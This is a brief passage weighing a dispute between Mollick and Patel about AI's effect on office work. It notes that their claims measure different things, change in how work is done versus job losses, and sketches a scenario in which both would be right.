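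None of these tests could settle the matter until Mollick said how much change he means. Patel gave a figure, but it was for job losses. If half of all office workers spent their days checking and directing AI, and one in ten lost their jobs, Mollick and Patel could both claim to be right.
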